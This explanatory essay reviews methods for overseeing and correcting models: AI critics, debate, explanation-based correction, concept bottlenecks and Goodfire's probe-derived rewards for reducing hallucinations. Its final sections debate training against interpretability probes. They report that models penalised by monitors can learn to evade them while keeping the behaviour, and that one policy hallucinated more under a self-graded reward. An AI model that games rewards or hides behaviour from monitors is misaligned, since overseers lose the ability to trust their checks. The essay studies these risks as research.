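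Imaginary bugs can make up a large share of a critic's objections. Suppose 30 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic objects to 24 of those and to 14 of the 70 sound ones. More than a third of its objections are then false. A rater who believes them all will catch most of the bugs but also teach the reward model that 14 sound programs are bad. The critic helps only if checking an objection is easier than finding the bug, which is usually true of a reproducible crash and less often true of a complaint about design.

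### Debate

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. This is meant to make lying risky, because a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

In early experiments from 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for both the right and the wrong answer to hard reading questions. This did not improve their accuracy, and neither did adding a round of counter-arguments. Humans wrote the arguments, so weak language models do not explain the result.

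Later experiments went better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people debated questions about stories that the judge had not read, and they could reveal short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time, against 74% when they heard from a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments.

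The 60% is easy to beat, because people who can't read the story are almost guessing. Michael and colleagues' comparison with a single adviser is more informative, and it shows a gain of 10 points. The quotations may be an important part of the success, since they give the judge reliable evidence to check the arguments against. All these experiments used questions whose answers are in a text. When a dispute depends on expertise the judge lacks, no short quotation will settle it, and the more persuasive side may win.

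### Better ways to show the work

Raters might also judge better if the same outputs were presented differently. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) argues that researchers too often treat the rating screen as a minor detail, and describes two alternatives to showing a pair of outputs side by side.

The first is for robots and similar agents. It groups a policy's behaviours by similarity and arranges the groups around a circle, with lines that show earlier judgements and the suggested next comparison. The rater picks two groups and says which is better. One judgement between a group of five and a group of four labels 20 pairs, which saves effort. But if the group of five is judged better and one of its behaviours is bad, all four pairs containing that behaviour get the wrong label.

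The second, DxHF, is for text. A language model splits both answers into separate claims, fades the ones that matter less to the question, and links claims on the same subject. A loan officer comparing two long letters could then see at once that one attributes the refusal to debts and the other to length of employment, but she could not see which is true. She would also depend on the model, because she may never consider a claim that it left out or faded.

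Shi suggests going further by using models to summarise long outputs and mark possible problems for the rater. This would build an AI critic into the rating screen, so raters would also see its false alarms.

Wen and colleagues point out that most tests of such assistance have not used subtle, misleading errors. A harder test would be to train a policy on the judgements of people who have this assistance. Training would then reward mistakes that both the rater and the critic miss, so a critic that catches most errors in today's outputs might catch far fewer after training.

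## Correcting a model by correcting its explanations

Raters who judge only a model's outputs can't object when it reaches a right answer for a bad reason. Suppose the bank's network reads scanned loan applications. One branch prints a watermark on its forms, and almost all of that branch's customers repaid, so the network has learned to approve any form with the watermark. An officer who checks such an approval may well agree with it, and her label then reinforces the mistake. If a saliency map shows her that the network relied on the watermark, she can mark the reason as wrong while still accepting the decision.

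Explanatory interactive learning uses a person's objections to a model's explanations to update the model. The model makes a prediction and explains it, a person corrects the prediction or the explanation, and the model trains on the correction. The cycle then repeats with another case. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, point out that ordinary active learning can't handle a correct prediction with a wrong explanation, because it collects only labels.

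They also tested whether people notice such cases. Seventeen students watched a model learn to classify tiny images in three versions of the same session, with the same predictions each time. Without explanations, 6 students believed the model had learned the right rule. With explanations, 11 believed it when the highlighted pixels came to match the rule, and 2 when they did not.

### EluciDebug: editing the weight of a word

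Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built EluciDebug, a prototype for people who sort email into folders. For each message, it shows which words counted towards which folder and how strongly. A chart compares the sizes of the folders, and another panel has bars for every word the classifier uses. Users can drag a bar up or down, delete words and add new ones.

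This works because the classifier, a type called naive Bayes, has a separate number for every word in every folder. It multiplies each folder's share of the training messages by the probabilities of the words in the message, and picks the folder with the higher product. The probability of word $w$ in folder $c$ is

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x (p_{xc} + F_{xc})}$$

where $F_{wc}$ counts how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The number $p_{wc}$ adds imaginary occurrences, normally one per word, to keep the probability above zero. Dragging a bar changes $p_{wc}$.

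Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 40 times in the hockey folder, and 4 of those occurrences are "canadian". The word's probability is (1 + 4)/(10 + 40) = 0.10. If a user raises the word's $p$ from 1 to 11, the probability becomes 15/60 = 0.25. If its probability in the baseball folder is 0.04, each occurrence of "canadian" now favours hockey by about 6 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1. The other nine words lose a sixth of their probability in the hockey folder, which the user did not ask for. EluciDebug also raises $p$ as the user labels more messages, so the correction doesn't fade.

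In the study, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier for messages about hockey and baseball. It started with ten labelled messages, and another 1,185 were available to label. One group could only label messages, while the other could also see explanations and edit words.

| | Labels only | Explanations and word edits |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 40 |
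| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the words in use | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The second group made about 61 changes to words per person and ended with better classifiers, but the comparison favoured them because their classifiers ended with about 36 words, while the labels-only classifiers always used ten words that the system picked. When Kulesza and colleagues recomputed the classifiers with every word in the labelled messages, labelling alone produced better ones. For the same number of actions, however, labelling alone never did better. Editing words therefore makes most sense when labels are scarce, or when a user wants something specific, such as moving a colleague's emails to the sports folder only if they mention hockey.

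The gain in understanding is less impressive than it looks, because only the second group had a chart of the important words to consult during the questionnaire. The questions asked why a classifier would sort certain short messages as it did. About three quarters of the difference in scores came from words with no obvious link to the topic, which the chart would show. Both groups mostly missed that the size of the folders also matters, averaging 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8 on those questions.

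### CAIPI: new examples that vary the irrelevant part

A neural network has no single number for a watermark that a person could change, so the correction has to be made through training. Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, does this by adding training examples. LIME picks out the parts of the input that seem to have mattered to the prediction, and a person marks those that should not have. For each marked part, CAIPI makes $c$ copies of the input, changes that part in each copy, and keeps the label. At the bank, CAIPI would copy a repaid loan's application with the watermark removed or replaced, and each copy would still be labeled "repaid".

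A small calculation shows how this weakens a false cue. Suppose half the training loans were repaid, and the watermark appears on all of these and on none of the rest. The bank adds $c$ copies of every application, and a coin toss decides whether each copy shows the watermark. Among examples with the watermark, the share of repaid loans is then

$$\frac{1 + c/2}{1 + c}$$

This is 100% without copies, 75% with one copy, 62.5% with three and 58% with five. It stays above 50% because the original applications remain in the data.

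Teso and Kersting tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added a patch to a corner of every picture. Its shade depended on the class in the training pictures and was random in the test pictures. A network trained on these pictures classified only 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample for every training picture raised this to 82%, and adding more raised it above the 85% reached with a gradient penalty. These gains came under ideal conditions, since a program supplied the corrections and never missed a patch.

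The model must also be able to represent the correction. In another experiment, either of two rules could explain all the labels, and corrections were used to push the model towards one of them. The corrections had little effect on a linear classifier that spreads its weights over many inputs, but they clearly moved one that favours a few inputs.

### A penalty on inputs that should not matter

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the correction into the loss instead of the data. People fill in a table $A$, in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

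$$\begin{aligned}
L = {} & -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \\
& + \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2
\end{aligned}$$

where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the right class for example $n$, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to it. The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong answers. The second grows when a small change in a marked input would change the log probabilities. The third keeps all the parameters small.

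Suppose the bank's network gives a repaid loan a probability of 0.9 of being repaid, for a loss of $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$. If the gradient on the watermark is 2 and $\lambda_1$ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 2² = 2.0, for a total of 2.105. Without the watermark, the network might give a probability of only 0.7, but the loss would then be 0.357, and even a probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.693. Minimizing the total therefore means no longer relying on the watermark. If $\lambda_1$ were 0.05, the penalty would be 0.2, and the total with the watermark would be 0.305, which is lower than the 0.357 without it.

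The usual way to choose such a weight is to pick the value that gives the best accuracy on examples kept out of training. That fails here because those examples also have the watermark, so using no penalty would look best. Ross and colleagues instead recommend a weight that makes the first two terms about equally large. In their tests, a weight ten times too large or too small did little harm, but with a much larger one, the model's accuracy fell to chance.

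Training penalises large gradients for irrelevant inputs rather than rewarding them for relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. For example, a network that is already sure of its answer should have small gradients everywhere, even for relevant inputs.

The network had a test accuracy of 55% on handwritten digits with patches like those described above, compared with 96% on digits without patches. Marking every patch as irrelevant brought accuracy back up to that level.

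Another experiment used small images in which two rules gave the same answer, one about the four corners and one about three pixels at the top. The network always learned the corner rule. When Ross and colleagues penalised it for relying on the corners, it learned the other rule. This required marking the corners in about 5% of the images, or in only 50 images if every batch of training data included some marked ones.

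Such marks can also replace labels. When the marks ruled out everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, instead of almost 10,000, but those marks nearly revealed the rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy when there were few examples, perhaps because the rule that remained was harder to learn.

If nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant, the same loss can produce several models for an expert to choose from. The first model is trained normally. The next is trained with a penalty on the inputs that had the largest gradients in the first, and so on, until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. On the digits, the second model ignored the patches well enough to match the accuracy achieved without them. Some later models began using the patches again, so an expert would still have to inspect each one.

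### Better explanations without a better model

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) treats counterexamples and the gradient penalty as two updates for the same loop. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six such updates. They measured accuracy and also how strongly explanations still highlighted the false cue. These are some of their results on Fashion-MNIST with patches, where a network trained without patches reached 89.1%:

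| Update | Test accuracy | Highlighting of the patch by input gradients | Highlighting of the patch by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 25.0% | 57.6% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.4% | 0.0% | 27.4% |
| Penalty on GradCAM maps | 78.6% | 2.1% | 38.1% |
| Counterexamples | 87.7% | 8.1% | 31.1% |
| Reward for highlighting the right part | 58.2% | 29.4% | 51.4% |

The gradient penalty completely removed the patch from the explanation used in training, but LIME still highlighted it. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explanation method. In this case the model itself was probably fine, since it was as accurate on random patches as a network that had never seen any. An officer who saw only LIME's explanation would wrongly conclude that her correction had failed.

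The opposite error is more dangerous. On the digits, GradCAM's map for an uncorrected network did not highlight the patch, even though the drop in accuracy showed that the network had relied on the patch. Someone using that map would have found nothing to correct.

A gradient penalty can also fail to remove a model's dependence on a cue. Input gradients are faithful to the model only for very small changes, although Ross and colleagues call them necessarily faithful. Suppose the bank's network raises an applicant's score sharply when the watermark's darkness passes 0.5, and the score is flat on both sides. Every form in the training data has a darkness of 0 or 1, so the gradients and the penalty are all zero. Removing the watermark would still change the decision. Counterexamples would reveal this dependence because they make the large change directly.

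Even a successful correction removes only the cue that somebody marked. Friedrich and colleagues also used photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain coloured patches unrelated to the diagnosis. The updates reduced the highlighting of the patches in most cases, but none raised accuracy above the original 88.4%. After they penalised gradients on the patches, the maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a second false cue that they had not known about. They see this as a benefit of the loop, because people could now mark the corners too. That is reasonable, but the maps don't show how many more rounds of correction the model would need.

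The networks in these experiments were small. Ross and colleagues' had two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and Friedrich and colleagues left large pretrained models to future work. One of their six methods penalises influence functions instead of gradients, and the amount of computation it needs was already a problem at this scale. Text adds another difficulty because a word can be irrelevant to one task and essential to another, whereas a patch is irrelevant in every picture. For example, a postcode should not affect a loan decision but is essential to the address on the letter, so a mark on it would have to apply only to the loan decision.

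### CINCER: showing the example behind a suspicion

An officer may find it easier to compare two applications than to read a saliency map. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, use a training example to explain why a model doubts a label. Their method, CINCER, is for examples that arrive one at a time with unreliable labels. For each new example, it computes

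$$\mu = P(\hat y \mid x) - P(\tilde y \mid x)$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's prediction and $\tilde y$ is the label that came with the example. If the model gives "repaid" a probability of 0.85 and the record says "defaulted", $\mu$ is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. When $\mu$ exceeds a threshold, CINCER searches the training data for the example that does most to make the model doubt the new label.

The officer sees both applications and can relabel either or both. Probably either the new label is wrong, or the older one is wrong and misled the model. Earlier methods checked only the incoming example, so a wrong label that entered the data early stayed there and could hide similar mistakes later.

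Influence functions find the older example, but Teso and colleagues got unstable results from them when labels were noisy and training had not reached a minimum. So they replaced the second derivatives in the formula with the Fisher information matrix, an approximation based on the gradients of the model's predicted probabilities. This approximation worked best when they used only the network's top layer. They also restricted the search to examples whose label matches the model's prediction, so the officer can see the older record as evidence for that prediction.

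Teso and colleagues report that relabelling these older examples substantially improved the data and models. But the method works only when the model's prediction differs from a label. If the bank had mistakenly recorded all its freelancers as defaulters, the model would predict "defaulted" for the next freelancer too, $\mu$ would be zero, and the officer would never see the error.

### Concept bottleneck models: correcting a step of the computation

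Attributions and influential examples can misdescribe a model because they are separate from its computation. A concept bottleneck model avoids this by making the explanation a step on the way to the answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resize one layer of a network so that it has one unit for each concept on a list that people wrote. The final answer depends on the input only through these units:

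$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

In one task, the model estimates ten concepts from an X-ray of a knee, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and uses them to predict the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the value for bone spurs, and the model recomputes the severity.

At the bank, the two concepts might be a steady income and heavy debts. Suppose the network gives a freelancer 0.2 for steady income and 0.6 for heavy debts, and the final score is 3 × steady income − 2 × heavy debts − 0.5. The score is −1.1, which gives a repayment probability of 0.25. The officer knows that the freelancer has a long contract and changes the value for steady income from 0.2 to 1. The score rises to 1.3 and the probability to 0.79, so the bank makes the loan.

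The officer's change affects only this applicant. The network's parameters stay the same, so it will make the same error on the next freelancer unless the bank also adds the corrected concept to the training data.

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. They can learn separately, with $f$ using the true concepts. Or $g$ can learn first, and $f$ then learns from its predictions. Or both can learn together, by minimising

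$$\sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

where $L_Y$ is the loss on the answer, $L_{C_j}$ is the loss on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the units must match the concepts. On the X-rays, training both parts together gave a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network, 0.418 against 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as the colour of the wings, the error rate was 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and 24.0% for parts trained separately. When the team simulated a person who corrected some of the concept mistakes, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network.

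Joint training can also let other information through the concept units. Suppose the network gives every applicant with a steady income a value of 0.9 if the form has the watermark and 0.7 if it doesn't. Both values count as "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate to an officer who checks it, but $f$ can use the difference to favour the branch with the watermark. If she set the value to 1 for an applicant without a watermark, $f$ would also treat the form as if it had one.

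A larger $\lambda$ limits this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) acknowledges that its results depend heavily on this weight, which was only 0.01 for the birds. Training the two parts separately keeps $f$ from learning to use such hidden signals, but it raises the error rate on the birds. Neither remedy stops $g$ from using the watermark to predict steady income. Koh and colleagues note that a skewed set of test examples can make concepts look accurate even when a model has learned them from false cues.

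### The corrections that people actually give

In most of these experiments, a program gave the feedback instead of a person, which is easy when the researchers have planted the patch themselves. Friedrich and colleagues also tested incomplete feedback. With complete marks on the Fashion-MNIST patches, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 31.1 points, and with incomplete marks by 24.2. Counterexamples gained 29.4 points with complete marks but only 3.4 with incomplete ones, because the new copies still showed part of the patch. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete feedback is nearly as good as correct feedback, which overstates these results.

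They also tested the methods with marks in arbitrary places. One of the six methods, which penalises a different kind of attribution, gained 17.8 points on the digits with arbitrary marks and 18.2 with correct ones. Its improvement therefore had almost nothing to do with whether the marks were correct. Any study that credits an improvement to people's corrections needs to include this comparison.

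People also disagree about concepts. The bird attributes in Koh and colleagues' data were so noisy that the team replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow received that label. This removes careless mistakes, but also real differences between birds of the same species.

The order in which people see a model's successes and failures could bias their corrections too. Earlier work had found that people who saw a model do well at first later relied on it too much. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 713 people in a task closer to real correction. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier did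 not exist, so the researchers could decide when it appeared to make mistakes.

Halfway through the first experiment, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. In all three groups, people's final boxes covered about 76% of the face's true area on average. Order had its clearest effect on wrong boxes in difficult photographs, where people who had seen many early mistakes ended with boxes that overlapped the wrong ones by 19%, compared with 24% in each of the other groups. In the second experiment, the classifier supposedly received an update between two sessions. Its earlier performance did not affect how much people agreed with it afterwards and had only tiny effects on the quality of their corrections.

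Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order is not a serious problem for this kind of learning. The evidence is good for simple visual tasks, but everybody already knows what a face looks like. Order might more easily sway an officer who is unsure whether a short employment history matters.

More worryingly, people in the same study often moved a correct explanation to a worse position. When the box was already in the right place on a difficult photograph, their final boxes overlapped it by only 67% on average in the first experiment. In a real system, training on these corrections would push the model away from the right reason. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict ban partly because people's marks may be imprecise, and Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to non-experts' counterexamples.

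People may stop correcting a model if their corrections are given less weight. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback once the system seemed to disregard it. EluciDebug immediately shows the effect of every edit and has an undo button. With a neural network, the officer has to wait for the bank to retrain it, and a single mark may make no visible difference. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) list eight principles, including faithful explanations, easy reversal and always honouring feedback. They found no general method that satisfied all eight.

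## Using readouts of the model's internals as a reward

Correcting a model through its explanations requires a person's attention for every correction, which is far too slow for long factual answers. When Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google, answers a knowledge question at length, it makes about 65 checkable claims, and about 15 of them are unsupported, or "hallucinations". To reward the model for avoiding hallucinations, a person would have to look up every claim in every training answer.

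If a model's activations differ when it writes a claim that is likely to be false, a probe might detect the difference, and its score could serve as the reward. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, tested this idea in *Features as Rewards* (February 2026) under the name reinforcement learning from feature rewards. The paper suggests several reasons why a model might still write such claims despite this internal signal. The model may not reliably distinguish requests for facts from requests for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers. Or the part of the network that checks facts may have little influence on the output.

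### From web searches to probes

The probes needed labelled examples, which the team collected from two language models:

1. Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out almost five million claims and checked each one twice by web search. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest.
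3. The team told Gemma which claims were suspect and had it keep, correct or retract each one. To retract a claim is to withdraw it without offering a replacement.
4. Gemini graded the results. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, but 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing.

The team then trained four probes on Gemma's activations. One locates claims in an answer, and another estimates whether a claim is false. The other two grade corrections and retractions.

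Reinforcement learning could then run without web searches. The policy, which started as a copy of Gemma, wrote an answer. A second copy, whose parameters never changed, read the answer, and the probes used its activations to locate and flag doubtful claims. For each flagged claim used in training, the policy wrote 32 corrections or retractions. The frozen copy read these too, and a grading probe estimated the probability that each had succeeded. The reward was based on that probability.

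Retractions are easier than corrections, and a policy that earned the same reward for both might retract everything, so the team multiplied the reward for a retraction by 0.65. If the probes gave both a correction and a retraction a probability of 0.8, the correction would earn 0.8 and the retraction 0.52. A further adjustment kept the ratio near 60 corrections to 40 retractions. Gemma also judged whether the text was readable and specific, and vague attempts earned nothing.

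### Why the probes read a frozen copy

Training increases the reward by following its gradient, which for a reward $r$ on a text $y$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big], \qquad r(y) = p\big(h_0(y)\big)$$

Here $h_0(y)$ is the frozen copy's activations on the text, and $p$ is the probe. The policy's parameters $\theta$ affect the reward only through the probability of writing each text. Changing the policy's own activations can therefore raise the reward only if it also changes what the policy writes.

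The result would have been different if the team had applied the probe to the policy's own activations and included its score in the loss. The gradient would then pass through the probe, so training could change the activations to improve the score without improving the text.

A frozen copy removes this route, but the policy can still overoptimise by learning to write texts that the probe scores incorrectly. Goodfire has some evidence that a poor reward would have led to overoptimisation. In an earlier version of the experiment, the reward came from grades that Gemma wrote for its own corrections, and the policy ended up hallucinating more.

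### What the 58% consists of

Goodfire reports 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 test questions, but most of the reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers. They stop it at a doubtful claim, and the policy inserts a correction or retraction before it continues. For the best result, it wrote 32 candidates each time and used the probes to choose one. The averages over three training runs show where the reduction comes from:

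| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy without inserted corrections | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy with corrections in its text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the errors that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Without the probes, the trained policy would give only the first 10 points. Even these were a by-product, because the training rewarded the policy for repairing false claims, not for avoiding them.

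The 35 points come from what the model writes after a correction, when it no longer builds on the error and may also be more careful. Much of this effect occurs without the new reward. Inserting corrections into the untrained model's answers reduced later errors by about 25%. Counting the errors that its corrections resolved, the untrained model's total reduction was about 31%. Fine-tuning on examples graded by Gemini raised this to 39% in a single run. The reward therefore probably accounts for somewhat less than half of the headline figure, which is still substantial.

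The last 13 points are a net figure. The probes caught 5.4 of the remaining 9.6 errors per answer, and the policy resolved 3.1 of those. But the probes also flagged 0.9 supported claims per answer, and the trained policy changed all of them, whereas the untrained model had left 29% to 44% of such claims alone. One would expect this difference because the reward gave no credit for keeping a claim. In about 3% of answers, the insertions disrupted the text. In one answer about a court case, the model correctly fixed an early mistake, then wrote that it did not know of the case and kept retracting what it had written.

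The side effects were otherwise small. The trained policy made about as many claims as before, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. In comparisons of whole answers, Gemini picked the trained policy's 50.9% of the time. Scores on most standard benchmarks hardly changed, but accuracy on MMLU's exam questions fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

### Whose judgement the reward contains

The researchers trained the probes on Gemini's judgements, with no person labelling the five million claims, and also used Gemini to grade the final test with much the same instructions. If Gemini consistently accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes will probably learn to accept it too, the reward will not discourage the policy from making such claims, and the test will not reveal the error. The researchers manually checked more than 500 random examples, which could expose a common error but could easily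 miss one that affects a single subject.

People still decided what counted as a claim, what made a correction successful and how much less a retraction was worth than a correction. The 0.65 is a value judgement. A hospital might want a higher number if it would rather have a model withdraw a doubtful dose than guess a new one.

Goodfire estimates that the probes were about 90 times cheaper than Gemini's web searches. For the first 300 steps of training, the searches would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 of computing for the probes. This comparison leaves out the searches used to create the probes' training data, which would have cost roughly $58,000 at the same price per request. With those included, the first training run would be only five or six times cheaper. Later runs could reuse the probes, which would increase the saving.

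It is also unclear how much of the reward reflects uncertainty already represented in Gemma. When the team used the probes to choose among 256 corrections and retractions from the untrained model, the choice succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 22% when Gemma graded the same candidates in writing. This suggests that Gemma's activations contain information that it does not express. But the correction probe was trained on almost 490,000 examples graded by Gemini, while Gemma had no such training as a grader, so some of the probes' advantage may come from Gemini. Training the same kind of probe on a different model that reads Gemma's text would help separate the two explanations.

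An unreviewed forum post, *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL*, describes training Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, with rewards for correct answers and for ten sparse autoencoder features associated with correct solutions, and penalties for ten features associated with wrong ones. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 64% to 83% when the features were used to score separate tokens, but reached only 76% when they were used to score whole solutions. A program can already check these answers, so the features add detail to an existing reward, whereas Goodfire's probes replace a check that would be too expensive.

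### The case for directing what a model learns

Goodfire wants to go well beyond probes for false claims. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Thomas McGrath, the company's chief scientist, describes current training as guesswork in which developers choose the data, train the model, test it, then adjust the data and try again. He would rather inspect what each example is about to teach the model and keep only the part that people want.

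His example is a set of mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate. A model that trains on them gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can split the training signal into parts that people can recognise. The part for internal feature $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{j,t}\,\big(d_j \cdot g_t\big)$$

where $f_{j,t}$ is the feature's strength at token $t$, $d_j$ is its direction, $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the activations there, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Someone who writes "stop talking like a pirate" could then have the system leave out the features with pirate labels. This would address the main weakness of written feedback, which is that training has to guess which parts of the model a comment refers to.

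McGrath says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work because the model finds another way to represent the style. His alternative, which he calls "not fighting gradient descent", is to steer the model towards a different solution that still fits the data. He says that algorithms for this exist and have worked in Goodfire's experiments so far. The hallucination study supports the idea that internals can guide training, but it does not test this kind of selection, because its probes only score finished text. Selection also depends on accurate feature labels. If the feature labelled "pirate" also responds to sailing terms, the model may fail to learn those too.

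### Does training use up the check?

Critics object that a readout loses its value as an independent check once training optimises against it. Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes two of them in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that developers should train only on a model's final output, and called training on an analysis of how the model produced that output "the most forbidden technique".

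Suppose 20 of a model's 100 claims are false and a probe flags 18 of them. After training on the probe's score, the model might have dropped all 18, or it might still make ten of them in a form that the probe misses. The probe flags nothing in either case, so only a check not used in training can distinguish the two. Even if the model has dropped all 18, the probe can't find the two false claims it missed from the start.

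In Goodfire's experiment, the probes remained useful after training. The probe that detects false claims caught about 62% of unsupported claims in the starting model's answers and 61% in the trained policy's, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because that probe never supplied the reward. The grading probes supplied it, and they chose corrections equally well whether they read the trained policy's activations or the frozen copy's. Gemini's grades also improved, with the share of probe-detected errors resolved in a single attempt rising from 17% to 52%, so the policy was not just learning to score well on the probes.

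The critics' strongest cases, however, differ from Goodfire's task. A developer can use a web search to check whether a claim is false, and so find out if a probe for false claims has stopped working, but no search can show whether a model intends to deceive. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of experiments with such training, also points out that the honest option is easy to find in Goodfire's task, because the model can state what it knows and admit ignorance about the rest. If honesty lost the model a lot of reward, training would push it much harder towards evading the probe. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that models penalised by a monitor can learn to avoid the penalty without giving up the behaviour, and that better design reduces this.

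### Proposals for keeping a check in reserve

McGrath accepts that the tension is real and suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. Training needs fast tools because they run constantly, while a test before release could use slower, more thorough ones. The experiments with corrected explanations already did this on a small scale by training on input gradients and checking with LIME. But the second tool doesn't provide an independent check if it fails in the same way as the first. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and he calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical for now.

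The 2026 review turns this into a rule. Developers may train on a measure of good behaviour, whether it comes from outputs or internals, provided that they keep other measures, uncorrelated with it, for checking. This seems a better principle than a ban on training on internals, because a typical reward model is already close to a probe. It computes its score from a language model's last-layer activations. The rule is hard to apply, because researchers do not yet know how correlated the different measures are.

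Byrnes agrees with the critics about straightforward training of language models on such readouts, but describes a design that avoids the most obvious failure. He compares it to compassion, in which just believing that a distant friend is suffering makes a person feel bad. The feeling changes what the person wants but does not directly change the belief. A model built this way would have separate parts for beliefs and desires. The reward would be based on a readout of the beliefs but would update only the desires.

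Byrnes has since added that if the model happens to find a plan that avoids detection, the reward will still make that plan more common. His design only stops training from directly reshaping the beliefs to create such plans. Ordinary language models don't separate beliefs from desires in this way, so the design can't simply be applied to them. Goodfire's frozen copy has a similar benefit, because training cannot change the activations that the probes read, but it requires a second model rather than dividing one in two.

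*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes that developers run their safety evaluations on the version of the model from before such training and trust the new version no more than the old one. It also rules out training for capabilities afterwards. This rule is cautious, but if the training did make the model more honest, the developer could not use the evaluations to show it.

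### Whether to do the research

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an online essay, argues that experiments have to settle whether to train on internals. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and the essay argues that there is no reason in principle to accept this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Internals may also be the easiest place to specify some aims, such as doing the right thing for the right reason. Nobody yet knows whether a new probe or other tools would still work after training against an old probe. The essay adds that interpretability has not yet proved reliable as a final test, so the check that critics want to protect may be of little use at present.

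A commenter replies that developers who train on outputs can still check the written reasoning and then the activations, but if they train on activations and the warning signs disappear, they have nothing further to check. The essay's author answers that internals can be probed in more than one way, so if simple probes fail, more complicated ones or probes for other concepts may still work. That is possible, but the experiments would have to show it.

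The same commenter worries about how companies will use the results, because they tend to use a helpful technique until somebody proves that it hides problems, when they should first have to show that it does not. This is a good argument against using such rewards in a widely deployed model without a separate check. It is a weaker argument against experiments on small models, since those are how anyone would find out whether the technique hides problems. The essay's author expects the difficulty of changing large training systems to delay adoption. Another commenter thinks adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most, so practical difficulty is not much of a safeguard.

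### Keeping written reasoning out of the reward

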